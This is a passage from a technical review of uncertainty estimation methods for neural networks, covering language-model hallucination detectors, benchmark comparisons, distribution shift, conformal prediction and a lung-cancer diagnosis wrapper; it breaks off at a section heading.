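Conversion took 0.1 seconds for BERT and 1.4 seconds for Llama 2. After converting the pretrained BERT model, Yang and colleagues trained it on 130,319 questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension data set. Llama 2 needed no further training. This matches the Capsa manual, in which only the slow epistemic wrapper works without training after wrapping.

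They then ranked the answers by confidence and measured accuracy on the most confident ones. The table gives the accuracy in percent. "Own probability" means the probability the unconverted model assigned to its answer.

| Share answered | BERT, own probability | BERT, ensemble | BERT, dropout | BERT, dropout and MVE | Llama 2, own probability | Llama 2, epistemic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
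| 100% | 70.6 | 70.9 | 72.4 | 72.4 | 57.2 | 57.2 |
| 50% | 76.4 | 83.6 | 83.9 | 84.4 | 61.2 | 67.1 |
| 10% | 64.9 | 90.8 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 53.7 | 79.7 |
| 1% | 3.3 | 91.7 | 95.0 | 96.7 | 38.5 | 100 |

The wrapped models clearly did better, but the baseline results are strange. BERT's most confident answers were almost all wrong, possibly because of the choice of questions. SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that the text doesn't answer, so BERT can also output "no answer". Yang and colleagues ranked answers to only the 5,928 answerable questions, for which that output is always wrong. If BERT was most confident when it gave that output, its top-ranked answers would be errors. Leaving out the unanswerable questions also removes the cases in which declining to answer would be most appropriate.

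Llama 2 was tested on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer incorrectly. Because text written by people contains these mistakes, a model that imitates it may give a common misconception a high probability. TruthfulQA is therefore an unusually hard test for the model's own probability, and the baselines' poor results on it don't show that this probability is useless in general.

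Yang and colleagues conclude that regenerating answers until their method is highly confident makes the answers of a large language model (LLM) 100% correct, "eliminating hallucinations". The evidence is far too weak to support this. The published percentages imply that the top 1% contained about 13 answers. Even if one in five such answers were wrong, all 13 would be right about 5% of the time. Yang and colleagues also used an automatic measure of similarity, rather than human judgement, to decide whether answers were correct.

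The case for combining wrappers is stronger here than on the UCI sets, but still modest. When BERT answered half the questions, adding MVE to dropout produced 14 more correct answers out of 2,964. When it answered 10% of them, the addition produced 15 more out of 593. The combination took 1.2 times as long to run as the original model, while the ensemble took 5.0 times as long and was less accurate at both levels.

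### Newer methods for language models

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A mechanism called attention lets the model combine information from different tokens. It computes a score aᵢⱼ for each pair of tokens i and j, and a softmax turns the scores for token i into weights that add up to 1.

Hossain, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *UAT-LITE*, use dropout to change this mechanism in trained BERT-type classifiers. They run the model M times with dropout on and measure how much each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, varies between passes. The average standard deviation is the token's uncertainty U. In the default version, the new attention score is

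aᵢⱼ · exp(−λU(i)),

where λ sets the strength of the effect. Suppose token i has scores of 2 and 0 for two other tokens, which gives them weights of 0.88 and 0.12. With λ = 1 and U = 0.5, the scores become 1.21 and 0 and the weights 0.77 and 0.23.

Hossain and colleagues describe this as reducing the influence of unstable tokens. In the default version, however, the factor depends only on token i, so it shrinks all of that token's scores equally. This makes an uncertain token spread its own attention more evenly, but it doesn't directly make other tokens attend to it less. Other versions of the method use the uncertainty of token j.

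U is also a doubtful measure of epistemic uncertainty. If dropout acts directly on the embedding, U mainly measures how large a token's values are. With a dropout rate of 0.1, a value z becomes 0 in a tenth of the passes and z/0.9 in the rest, so its standard deviation is about a third of its size. Hossain and colleagues call U a proxy for epistemic uncertainty and use it as a control signal.

The method lowered the average calibration error on three language tasks from 0.1072 to 0.0964, or 10%. The abstract gives about 20%, which may be the average of the percentage reductions for each task. The largest improvement was on the MultiNLI sentence pairs, where the error fell from 0.0816 to 0.0638. The method also did better than ordinary dropout. But temperature scaling, which needs much less computation, had the lowest calibration error on data like the training data. Hossain and colleagues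 therefore recommend using the method together with temperature scaling when calibrated probabilities are needed.

*A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a separate detector of false statements, an uncertainty head added to a frozen language model. For each token, the head receives the probabilities of the most likely tokens and the attention weights from every layer on a few preceding tokens (two to five works best). A small transformer combines these inputs over the whole text and estimates the probability that a particular claim is false.

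They had each language model write texts, such as biographies, as training data. Another model, GPT-4o, split the texts into single claims and labelled each as supported, unsupported or impossible to judge. For the largest set, with 3,300 prompts, this cost about $100 per language model. They then tested the heads on texts about eight topics. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for Mistral 7B. The "random" column gives the share of false claims.

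| Topic | Random | Best score without training | Best earlier trained detector | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Films | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Inventions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
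| Events | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

The head had the best result on seven topics, although it was trained only on biographies. Also training it on other topics made almost no difference. The choice of inputs mattered more. With attention weights and probabilities, the head scored 64.2% on a separate set of biographies. Adding the model's hidden states, the internal values that many earlier detectors use, lowered this to 58.9%. Shelmanov and colleagues say that hidden states contain a lot of information about the topic, so a head that uses them is more likely to overfit.

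GPT-4o labelled both the training and test texts. If it makes the same kind of mistake on both, a trained detector can learn that mistake and gain an advantage over untrained scores. The comparison with other trained detectors is therefore more informative. The head predicts errors but doesn't distinguish between noise and missing knowledge, and it requires access to the model's attention weights.

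### Comparisons by other researchers

*Torch-Uncertainty* compares many methods by other researchers and one by its own authors, Packed-Ensembles. Packed-Ensembles uses fewer computing resources than a standard ensemble by packing several small networks into one. BatchEnsemble, Masksembles and MIMO also save resources, because their members share most of their weights.

One test used MUAD, a set of artificial street scenes in which the network must assign every pixel to a class such as road or car. In the table, overlap is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over the classes. The share answered is the largest share of pixels the network can label with an error rate of 5%. The last two columns concern kinds of objects that were absent from the training data. False alarms are familiar pixels that the score flags when the threshold is set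 to catch 95% of unfamiliar pixels.

| Method | Overlap (%) | Calibration error (%) | Share answered (%) | AUROC | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 71.6 | 0.51 | 96.8 | 0.813 | 57.2 |
| Dropout | 68.8 | 1.52 | 94.3 | 0.832 | 49.3 |
| MIMO | 71.0 | 0.44 | 95.8 | 0.801 | 59.3 |
| BatchEnsemble | 64.9 | 2.73 | 92.8 | 0.834 | 48.0 |
| Masksembles | 67.6 | 2.08 | 95.0 | 0.833 | 48.4 |
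| Packed-Ensembles | 71.9 | 1.91 | 97.0 | 0.826 | 53.0 |
| Full ensemble | 74.9 | 1.58 | 98.5 | 0.840 | 51.4 |

The full ensemble was best on three of the five measures. MIMO had the best calibration but was worst at detecting unfamiliar objects. BatchEnsemble raised the fewest false alarms but had the lowest overlap, meaning it labeled the scene least accurately. Dropout was better than the single network at detecting unfamiliar objects but worse on everything else.

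The full ensemble's calibration error was three times that of the single network. *Torch-Uncertainty* attributes this to the random changes to the training images. Averaging may also contribute, because it makes predictions less extreme and can leave an ensemble of well-calibrated networks underconfident. On ImageNet, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of a three-network ensemble from 0.03 to 0.01, the same as a single network's.

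In a test of BERT on film reviews, dropout improved the detection of texts from other fields, raising the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.72, but worsened the NLL from 0.27 to 0.31. An ensemble improved the AUROC to 0.75 and the NLL to 0.24. Its accuracy was only 0.45 percentage points higher, a difference of four of the 872 test sentences.

*Torch-Uncertainty* also covers two of the UCI sets that Lolla and colleagues used, but its NLL is rescaled and can't be compared with theirs. Ensembles again had the lowest NLL on both sets. Dropout had a worse NLL than a single network that predicts a mean and a variance (−0.07 compared with −0.13 on Boston, and 0.25 compared with 0.13 on concrete). On concrete, a network without a variance output had the smallest typical error (5.28, compared with 5.67 for the ensemble). This agrees with the mixed results that Landgraf and colleagues found when they added a variance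 output to depth models.

Independent comparisons contain mistakes too. *Torch-Uncertainty* reports 100% accuracy for dropout on one set of time series, while every other method scores between 72% and 79%. A printing error seems more likely than such a large gain.

### How measures, accuracy and tuning affect the ranking

The measures assess different properties, so a method can rank high on one and low on another. Gaussian Process Activations detected unfamiliar pictures well but slightly worsened the calibration of a digit classifier. With two classes, temperature scaling changes the stated confidence but not the order of the predictions, so it can greatly reduce calibration error without helping a user decide which inputs to refuse. *Torch-Uncertainty* reports a similar result on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. When the single network refused 20% of the pictures, its error rate on the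 rest was 9.81% without temperature scaling and 9.79% with it.

Ranking methods by calibration error can also favour an inaccurate network. On one of the time-series sets, MIMO had the lowest calibration error of seven methods, 3.7%, but also the lowest accuracy, 26%, compared with 43% for the most accurate method. MIMO's confidence matched its poor accuracy, but that doesn't make it the best choice.

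A more accurate network tends to look better in selective prediction even if its risk score is no better at finding errors. On ImageNet, the single network made 19.33 errors per 100 pictures. Refusing to answer 20 of the 100 removed 59% of those errors and left 7.85 among the other 80, an error rate of 9.81%. The ensemble started with 17.81 errors, and refusing 20 pictures removed 62% of them and left 6.83, an error rate of 8.54%. If it had removed only 59%, its error rate would have been 9.04%. Higher accuracy therefore accounts for about three fifths of the ensemble's improvement, and a better ranking of pictures by risk accounts for the rest.

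Some measures partly correct for this. TorchUncertainty's *API Reference* lists the area under the sparsification error curve, which compares the risk score with a perfect ranking of the same errors. Suppose four pixels have errors of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1 metres. Under a perfect ranking, the pixel with the 2.0 error is removed first, leaving an average of 0.53. If the risk score puts the pixel with the 1.0 error first instead, the average is 0.87, so the gap is 0.33 metres. The measure adds up these gaps as more pixels are removed. Doubling all the errors would double the gaps, so comparing networks fairly also requires dividing by the average error before any pixels are removed.

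Areas under the precision-recall curve are useful for comparing methods on the same topic, but not for comparing the difficulty of topics, because topics differ in their share of false claims. The uncertainty head scores lower on films (0.47) than on biographies (0.66), but its film score is 4.7 times the chance level, while its biography score is only 2.3 times.

Tuning can also change the ranking. *Bayesian Deep Neural Networks for Supervised Learning of Single-View Depth* (2021) tested dropout at different places in a depth network and found that putting it in every layer of the encoder worked best. A comparison that uses dropout in only a few layers could therefore make dropout look worse than it is. Lolla and colleagues don't state the dropout rate or the number of networks in their ensembles, so readers can't judge whether the comparison was fair to each method. In Hossain and colleagues'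 experiments, changing λ and the number of passes moved the calibration error by up to 0.007, which is more than half of their method's average improvement of 0.011.

The point at which training stops can also affect results. *Torch-Uncertainty* shows a network that reached its best value on different measures after different numbers of passes through the data, so its library can save a separate copy of the weights for each measure. A researcher who stops training at the highest accuracy may report a worse calibration error than the method could have achieved. One who picks the best copy for each measure reports a combination of results that no single network can achieve.

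## Tests on data that differ from the training data

Most standard test sets come from the same source as the training data, so they don't show how a risk score behaves when conditions change. A depth network trained on sunny streets may have to work in heavy rain, and a hospital may replace the scanner that produced its training images. To study such cases, researchers train a network on one dataset and test it on another that differs in a known way.

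### Three kinds of shift

Under covariate shift, the inputs appear in new proportions or under new conditions, but the correct answer for each input stays the same. For example, night pictures might rise from 10% of the data to 50%, or rain might blur the pictures. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) simulates a change in proportions with three UCI data sets, on house prices, concrete strength and wine quality. It splits each set into two clusters of similar examples, takes most of the training examples from the more varied cluster and tests on a different mix.

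In semantic shift, the inputs belong to a class the network never learned. For example, a classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog" will misclassify any image of a horse.

In concept shift, the relation between input and label changes. Suppose a network predicts that a house will sell for $300,000, with a standard deviation of $20,000. A year later, prices have risen by 20% and an identical house sells for $360,000, three standard deviations above the prediction. The description of the house is the same, so the network returns the same price and risk score.

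A score computed from the input alone cannot detect concept shift if the distribution of inputs stays the same. Such a score is a function s(x), so identical inputs get identical scores or, with dropout, scores from the same distribution. The old and new scores therefore have the same distribution, and the AUROC for telling them apart is 0.5. This applies to ensembles, reconstruction errors and feature densities.

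Only new labels can reveal the change. If the network's 90% intervals still have their stated coverage, about five of 50 recent sale prices should fall outside them, and 15 or more would fall outside in fewer than one in 10,000 such samples. This check has to wait for new labels, which may take months to arrive for house sales.

### Calibration on altered inputs

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large comparison of classifiers on data that differ from their training data. They altered the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. They also used 37 million records of online advertisements, from which the network predicts whether a user will click. In these records, they replaced category codes with random ones to imitate codes that appear and disappear over time.

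The table gives the expected calibration error. In a quarter of the altered test sets, the error was above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Advertisements, median | Advertisements, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
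| Dropout before the last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 | 0.100 | 0.136 |
| Dropout throughout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.116 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

Calibration worsened for every method as the distortion grew. On both image datasets, the ensemble had the lowest upper quartile of calibration error, so it was the best calibrated under the more damaging distortions. On the advertising data, dropout was the best calibrated, and the ensemble was no better than a single network. The ensemble still had the best median Brier score there. This score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so it also rewards accuracy.

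Temperature scaling uses one constant, chosen on unaltered examples. Suppose this constant gives a network 90% confidence and 90% accuracy on sharp pictures. Heavy blur might lower the accuracy to 50% but the confidence only to 75%. A larger constant would close the gap, but finding it requires labelled blurred pictures. On the advertisements, temperature scaling made the network's calibration worse.

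The results for dropout are relevant to wrappers that only change the end of a network. On CIFAR-10, dropout before the last layer left the median error slightly above a single network's, while dropout throughout the network cut it to about a quarter of the single network's. If blurring a picture of a cat makes the network extract frog-like features, a last layer that randomly drops some of those features will still tend to classify the picture as a frog. Ovadia and colleagues say that the last-layer methods did worse than an ordinary network on altered pictures. In their calibration figures for ImageNet, however, last-layer dropout reduced the median error from 0.102 to 0.071.

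The ensemble's advantage doesn't seem to come from its size alone. A single network with twice as many filters was no better calibrated under medium or strong distortion. Most of the gain came from the first five networks, although ensembles of up to 50 did slightly better.

Small test sets gave a misleading ranking of the methods. A method that learns a distribution for every weight did best on shifted handwritten digits, but the researchers found it hard to get working on ImageNet or with text. Several of the wrapper experiments described earlier, including Capsa's test with mislabelled 7s, also used handwritten digits.

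Semantic shift was harder for all the methods. In one test, the classifiers learned to recognise ten classes of bacteria from their DNA and then received a mixture of those ten and 60 others. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were correct.

### Methods that need only one pass

An ensemble of five networks needs about five times the computation of one, so researchers have looked for uncertainty scores that need a single pass. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* tests several of these scores on data that differ from the training data. The classification tests use the distorted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The tests that label every pixel of a street scene use distorted photographs from the Cityscapes data set and pictures from a driving simulator. The simulated training pictures show midday, and the test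 pictures range from midday to just after sunset, with up to four levels of rain.

The study measures how well each score separates correct predictions from wrong ones, and the table gives the AUROC. Three of the methods, SNGP, DDU and MIR, need one pass and special training. SNGP uses layers that roughly preserve distances and replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. DDU also uses distance-preserving layers, but its score is the density of the features. MIR also uses feature density, but trains a decoder to reconstruct the input so that the features retain more information.

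| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Cityscapes | Simulated streets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of a single network | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.729 | 0.744 |

The two density methods did worst on three of the four sets, and MIR was barely better than plain entropy on CIFAR-10. On the simulated streets, DDU did worse than chance, tending to give correctly labelled pixels slightly higher risk scores than mislabelled ones. Its network labelled pixels nearly as accurately as the other networks, so failure at the task doesn't explain this result. The density methods were, however, competitive at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

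A plausible explanation is that features contain much information unrelated to whether a prediction is right. For example, rain can make the features of a road unusual while the road stays easy to recognise. Capsa's representation score, which the study didn't test, can also measure the density of features, so the results are a reason not to treat a low score as a sign of an error.

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* concludes that SNGP consistently does better than the entropy of a single network. The table supports this for three datasets, but on the simulated street scenes SNGP scored 0.853 and entropy 0.854. Dropout also scored slightly below entropy on those scenes, and only the ensemble beat entropy, by 0.009. The methods that need more compute therefore had their smallest advantage on the shift that most resembles driving.

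### Intervals on real shifts

For networks that predict a number, the main question is whether intervals keep their coverage, the share of true values they contain. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, adjusted each method's intervals until they contained exactly 90% of the true values in a held-out set. They then measured coverage on test images from a different source or range. The table covers five methods that make a prediction for every input. These include split conformal prediction, ensembles, and mean and variance estimation.

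| Quantity to predict | Difference between training and test | Coverage in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cells, synthetic pictures | None | About 90% |
| Number of cells, synthetic pictures | 50–150 cells in training, 1–200 in the test | 59% for an ensemble with variance outputs |
| Wealth of a region, satellite pictures | Different African countries | 82–89% |
| Size of a brain tumour | Different scans, split at random | 82–89% |
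| Volume of a heart chamber | Contracted hearts in training, relaxed hearts in the test | 60–80% |
| Size of a skin lesion | Austrian pictures in training, Australian in the test | About 82% at best |
| Area of cell nuclei in tissue | Different hospitals and staining procedures | 55–70% for most methods |
| Area of buildings, aerial pictures | American cities in training, a more rural European area in the test | About 81% at best |

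No method reached 90% coverage on any of the six real data sets. When Gustafsson and colleagues widened the range of cell counts in steps, coverage fell each time. Ensembles performed best overall on the real data and tended to have shorter intervals. On the tissue pictures, however, conformal prediction had the best coverage, although its intervals were the same width for every picture.

Overall coverage can understate how badly the intervals fail on unfamiliar values. If the counts in the cell test are evenly spread from 1 to 200, about half of the pictures show between 50 and 150 cells. If the intervals contain the true count in 90% of those pictures, an overall coverage of 59% means that they contain it in only about 28% of the others.

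One remedy is to reject unfamiliar pictures. Gustafsson and colleagues fitted a density model to the features of the training pictures and rejected any test picture whose density fell below a threshold. They set the threshold to accept 95% of the held-out pictures. For the cells, this raised the coverage of a single network with a variance output from 54% to 89%. The network then made predictions for 54% of the test pictures, which is close to the share with familiar counts.

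The same remedy hardly helped with the heart images, where refusing 29% of them raised coverage only from 73% to 75%. The intervals for the refused images must have had a coverage of about 68%, so these images were only slightly riskier than the rest. Results on the other real data sets were similar. Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that real images may need better density models, but they do not establish the cause. Density may also be a poor guide to the size of an error, as it was on the simulated streets.

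### Coverage when the mix changes

Intervals can lose coverage even if every test picture resembles some of the training pictures. Suppose a network's intervals contain the true distance for 95% of pictures in group A, taken by day, and 45% of those in group B, taken at night. If 90% of the pictures are from group A, the overall coverage is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%.

If the camera later takes half of its pictures at night, the overall coverage is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 45% = 70%, even though the network, its intervals and its coverage within each group have not changed. Split conformal prediction has the same problem, since its 90% coverage guarantee holds only for the original mix of day and night pictures.

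Reweighting can restore the overall coverage. The engineer gives each calibration example a weight equal to its frequency in the new data divided by its frequency in the old data:

w(x) = p_new(x)/p_old(x).

Here a day picture gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a night picture gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The engineer chooses the error below which 90% of the total weight lies, rather than 90% of the calibration examples. In the exact version of the method, the new picture also has a weight, and the engineer treats its unknown error as infinite.

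Suppose the calibration set has 900 day and 100 night pictures, and an error threshold of 0.7 metres covers 855 of the day pictures and 45 of the night pictures. After weighting, each group counts for 500, so the covered pictures count for 475 + 225 = 700, or 70%. If a threshold of 1.5 metres covers 891 day and 81 night pictures, the weighted total is 495 + 405 = 900, which gives 90% coverage at the new mix, but the intervals are more than twice as wide.

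To compute the weights, the engineer needs to know how common each kind of input is in the new data, but doesn't need new labels. If the inputs fall into named groups, the engineer can count the unlabelled new pictures in each group. Otherwise, the engineer can train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a picture a probability of 0.8 of being new, the estimated weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Errors in this classifier lead to wrong weights, which can reduce coverage. If the true mix in the example were 10% day and 90% night, the threshold of 1.5 metres would give only 82.8% coverage.

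Rare groups also make the estimate less reliable. The standard formula (Σw)²/Σw² gives the number of equally weighted examples that a weighted set is worth. For the 1,000 calibration pictures, this is 360. If only 10 of them showed night scenes, it would be about 40, because those 10 pictures would carry half of the total weight.

Reweighting assumes that the relation between input and label hasn't changed, so it can't correct concept shift. It also requires calibration examples of every kind of input that appears in use. In the cell experiment, the calibration set contains no pictures with more than 150 cells, so reweighting can't correct for them. Reweighting the calibration pictures of American cities would help only if some of them showed areas like those in rural Europe.

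Reweighting restores coverage only on average. The intervals then contain the true distance for 99% of day pictures but 81% of night pictures. An engineer who can identify the groups could instead choose a separate threshold for each, which gives 90% coverage in both groups and therefore in any mix of them.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Many of the results for wrappers concern detecting unfamiliar inputs, such as Capsa's separation of streets from rooms and the test with house numbers by Bergna and colleagues. These results are weaker evidence about errors. *Torch-Uncertainty* treats detecting unfamiliar inputs, selective prediction and calibration under shift as separate tasks, each with its own measures.

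Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier's uncertainty and features are unsuitable for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The uncertainty is about which known label fits best, so it can be high for a familiar picture that shows both a desk and a chair. An aeroplane might have features that a classifier for cats and dogs associates strongly with cats.

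In tests of networks trained on ImageNet, pictures to which human labellers had assigned several correct labels got higher uncertainty scores than other familiar pictures. The AUROC for distinguishing them from pictures of unknown classes was only about 0.6. In another test, thresholds for scores based on the class outputs were set to accept 95% of the familiar pictures. These thresholds also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar pictures, averaged over 14 models and several data sets.

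Scores based on distance between features can fail for a different reason, called feature collapse. Li and colleagues trained a small network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A score based on distance from the familiar classes detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance, because training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs.

Larger pretrained models reduce the problem slowly. To estimate how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, which a real detector would not have. Even with the largest version of DINOv2, a vision model pretrained on pictures from the internet, this classifier fell more than five percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on unknown classes similar to those in ImageNet. The best real detector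 did worse, mainly because it had no information about which features would matter. Choosing the best features for each set of unfamiliar pictures raised the AUROC of the distance score by more than 10 percentage points on average for four smaller networks. However, a choice that suited one set made detection worse on others.

Li and colleagues go too far in calling the linear classifier's error irreducible, because a nonlinear classifier might separate the same features better and a detector could also use earlier layers. Their results still show that scale alone had not solved the problem for these models.

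Their argument against epistemic uncertainty is that a model trained on unlimited pictures of cats and dogs would become certain about its weights, so its epistemic uncertainty would vanish, even on pictures of horses. In an experiment, they applied the Laplace approximation to a last layer trained on aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training data grew, detection of unfamiliar inputs became worse and approached the level of the network without Laplace.

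The argument is convincing for a single linear layer, but less so for an ensemble of complete networks. Training on unlimited pictures of cats and dogs would make the networks agree about those animals, but it wouldn't determine their outputs for horses. They might still disagree about horses, especially if they learned different features.

A better model of the familiar data does not necessarily detect unfamiliar inputs better. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred at 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. It scores −2 and 2 as equally unfamiliar, although an input of −2 is almost certainly familiar. A badly wrong model centred far below 0 ranks larger inputs as more unfamiliar, which gives a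 higher AUROC of 0.921.

Training on examples of unfamiliar inputs helps if the examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs that the network meets in use. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with an extra "unknown" class that contained cups and skyscrapers. It recognised bottles and cans as unknown but not hamsters and mice. Training a network to be uncertain about a large set of other pictures improved the detection of most new classes, but it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on pictures with covariate shift, such as those taken in fog or with a new scanner. A user who wants correct answers on such pictures would be better off with no detector.

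Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a good way to detect errors under semantic shift, but may be a poor one under covariate shift. Suppose a network gets 5% of 900 familiar pictures wrong and 30% of 100 foggy ones (covariate shift). A score that ranks every foggy picture above every familiar one detects unfamiliarity perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but refusing all the foggy pictures avoids only 30 of the 75 errors and withholds 70 correct answers. If the 100 pictures instead show unknown classes (semantic shift), all the answers for them are wrong, and refusing them avoids 100 of 145 errors.

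A score that flags unfamiliar inputs can be useful even if the network is right about many of them. The error rate measured on familiar pictures doesn't apply to unfamiliar ones, so engineers have no evidence that the network is reliable on them. Lolla and colleagues propose that a self-driving car could hand control to a person when the score indicates that the network is likely to perform poorly. The score could also help engineers choose which new pictures to collect and label.

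The alarm is less useful when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If 10 of 10,000 pictures are unfamiliar and the threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones, about 500 familiar pictures will set off false alarms. Even if the score flags all 10 unfamiliar pictures, 98% of the alarms will be false. A person may be able to check that many pictures in an archive of X-rays, but a driver can't take over the wheel for hundreds of false alarms.

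### Adversarial noise

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that someone has designed to mislead a network. A common way to make one is to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel and move each pixel's brightness by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

Many tiny changes to a picture can add up to a large change in the prediction. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and raising or lowering any one of them by 0.01 changes the predicted distance by 0.0002 metres. If ε is 0.01 and all the pixel changes push the prediction in the same direction, the predicted distance changes by 2 metres. The effects of random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically changing the prediction by about 0.02 metres.

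Lolla and colleagues applied perturbations of increasing size ε to the indoor pictures in their depth experiment. They interpret this as gradually turning familiar inputs into unfamiliar ones. As ε grew, the predicted depths became worse, and the uncertainty scores became better at separating altered pictures from the originals, as measured by AUROC. The scores responded even to some changes that were hard for a person to see.

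The trend appears in charts, but the text gives no figures for it. A rising trend means that the score separates the weakest perturbations least well. To judge whether the score would warn of danger in time, an engineer would need to check that the AUROC is already high at the ε where the depth errors become dangerous. The test also doesn't cover an attacker who designs the perturbation both to mislead the network and to keep the risk score low.

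## Evidence from medicine and industry

The two main types of non-small cell lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, need different treatments. Pathologists usually tell them apart by examining stained tissue under a microscope. TRUECAM is a wrapper for models that do this from digital scans of whole slides. According to an announcement from Vanderbilt Health, its developers in Nashville and Hong Kong published it in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in June 2026, with tests on two American slide collections, a set of out-of-scope slides and a sequence of images from Queen Mary Hospital in Hong Kong. The announcement gives no error rates for the hospital images. The figures below come from an earlier preprint by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, which doesn't include those images.

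### How TRUECAM works

A scanned slide is too large for a network to process at once, so software cuts it into hundreds or thousands of tiles. In the main experiments, an image network called Inception-v3 classifies each tile, and the average over all tiles gives the diagnosis.

TRUECAM first rebuilds the network as an SNGP, the design with distance-preserving layers and a Gaussian process at the end. It trains Inception-v3 from scratch. For UNI and CONCH, two large models pretrained on pathology images, it reuses the image encoder and trains only a small network that combines the encoder's outputs.

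The second component discards ambiguous tiles. Many tiles show healthy tissue but carry the label of the whole slide, which adds noise to the training data. If the network gives the two cancer types probabilities p₀ and p₁, a tile's ambiguity is 1 − |p₀ − p₁|. A tile with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.2, and one with 0.55 and 0.45 scores 0.9. For Inception-v3, the researchers grouped similar tiles, removed the most ambiguous group (two thirds of the training tiles) and trained again. Accuracy rose, but it fell when they removed the same number of tiles at random.

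Finally, conformal prediction turns the probabilities into a set of answers. If the threshold is 0.3, a patient with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 gets one diagnosis. A patient with 0.6 and 0.4 gets both, which amounts to a refusal to choose, so the case goes to a pathologist.

### Error rates and refusals

The first collection, from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), has one slide from each of 941 patients. Zhang and colleagues set aside 100 patients for calibration and 89 for testing, and averaged the results over 20 trained networks, with 500 random splits for each. The table shows the results for Inception-v3. The last column is for a version that keeps the ambiguous tiles, and is partly calculated from published percentages.

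| Result for 89 patients | Original network | TRUECAM, 95% target | SNGP with conformal prediction, 99% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 75 | About 70 | About 32 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 14 | Fewer than 4 | Fewer than 1 |
| Referred to a pathologist | 0 | About 15 | About 56 |

At the 95% target, the system refers 17% of patients and makes about ten fewer errors, which is a useful trade-off. At the 99% target, TRUECAM cut the error rate by 93.8%, but the version in the table referred nearly two thirds of the patients, and discarding ambiguous tiles did not increase the number of correct diagnoses.

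The size of the calibration set helps explain this. With 100 patients and a 99% target, the threshold is the 100th-lowest score (101 × 0.99, rounded up), which is the highest in the set. One patient whom the network got badly wrong therefore sets the threshold for everyone else.

A referral never counts as an error, because a set with both diagnoses always contains the right one. At the 99% target, 1.9% of the definite diagnoses were therefore wrong, nearly twice the 1% a doctor might assume.

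The second collection, from the Clinical Proteomic Tumor Analysis Consortium (CPTAC), has 1,306 slides from 416 patients. The researchers recalibrated the TCGA-trained networks on 100 of these patients before testing them on the rest. A hospital that wanted the same guarantee would also need its own labelled cases. At the 99% target, the version that keeps all tiles gave a correct diagnosis for only about 66 of the remaining 316 patients, though this was 30 more than with repeated dropout. Discarding ambiguous tiles raised the number further.

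Newer models benefit less. UNI was wrong for 6.9% of TCGA patients, and TRUECAM without refusals lowered its error rate by a tenth, to about 6.2%. TITAN already had an error rate below 5%, so conformal prediction with a 95% target gave some patients an empty set, meaning no diagnosis, to bring coverage down to the target. A model this accurate needs a stricter target.

### Slides from other cancers

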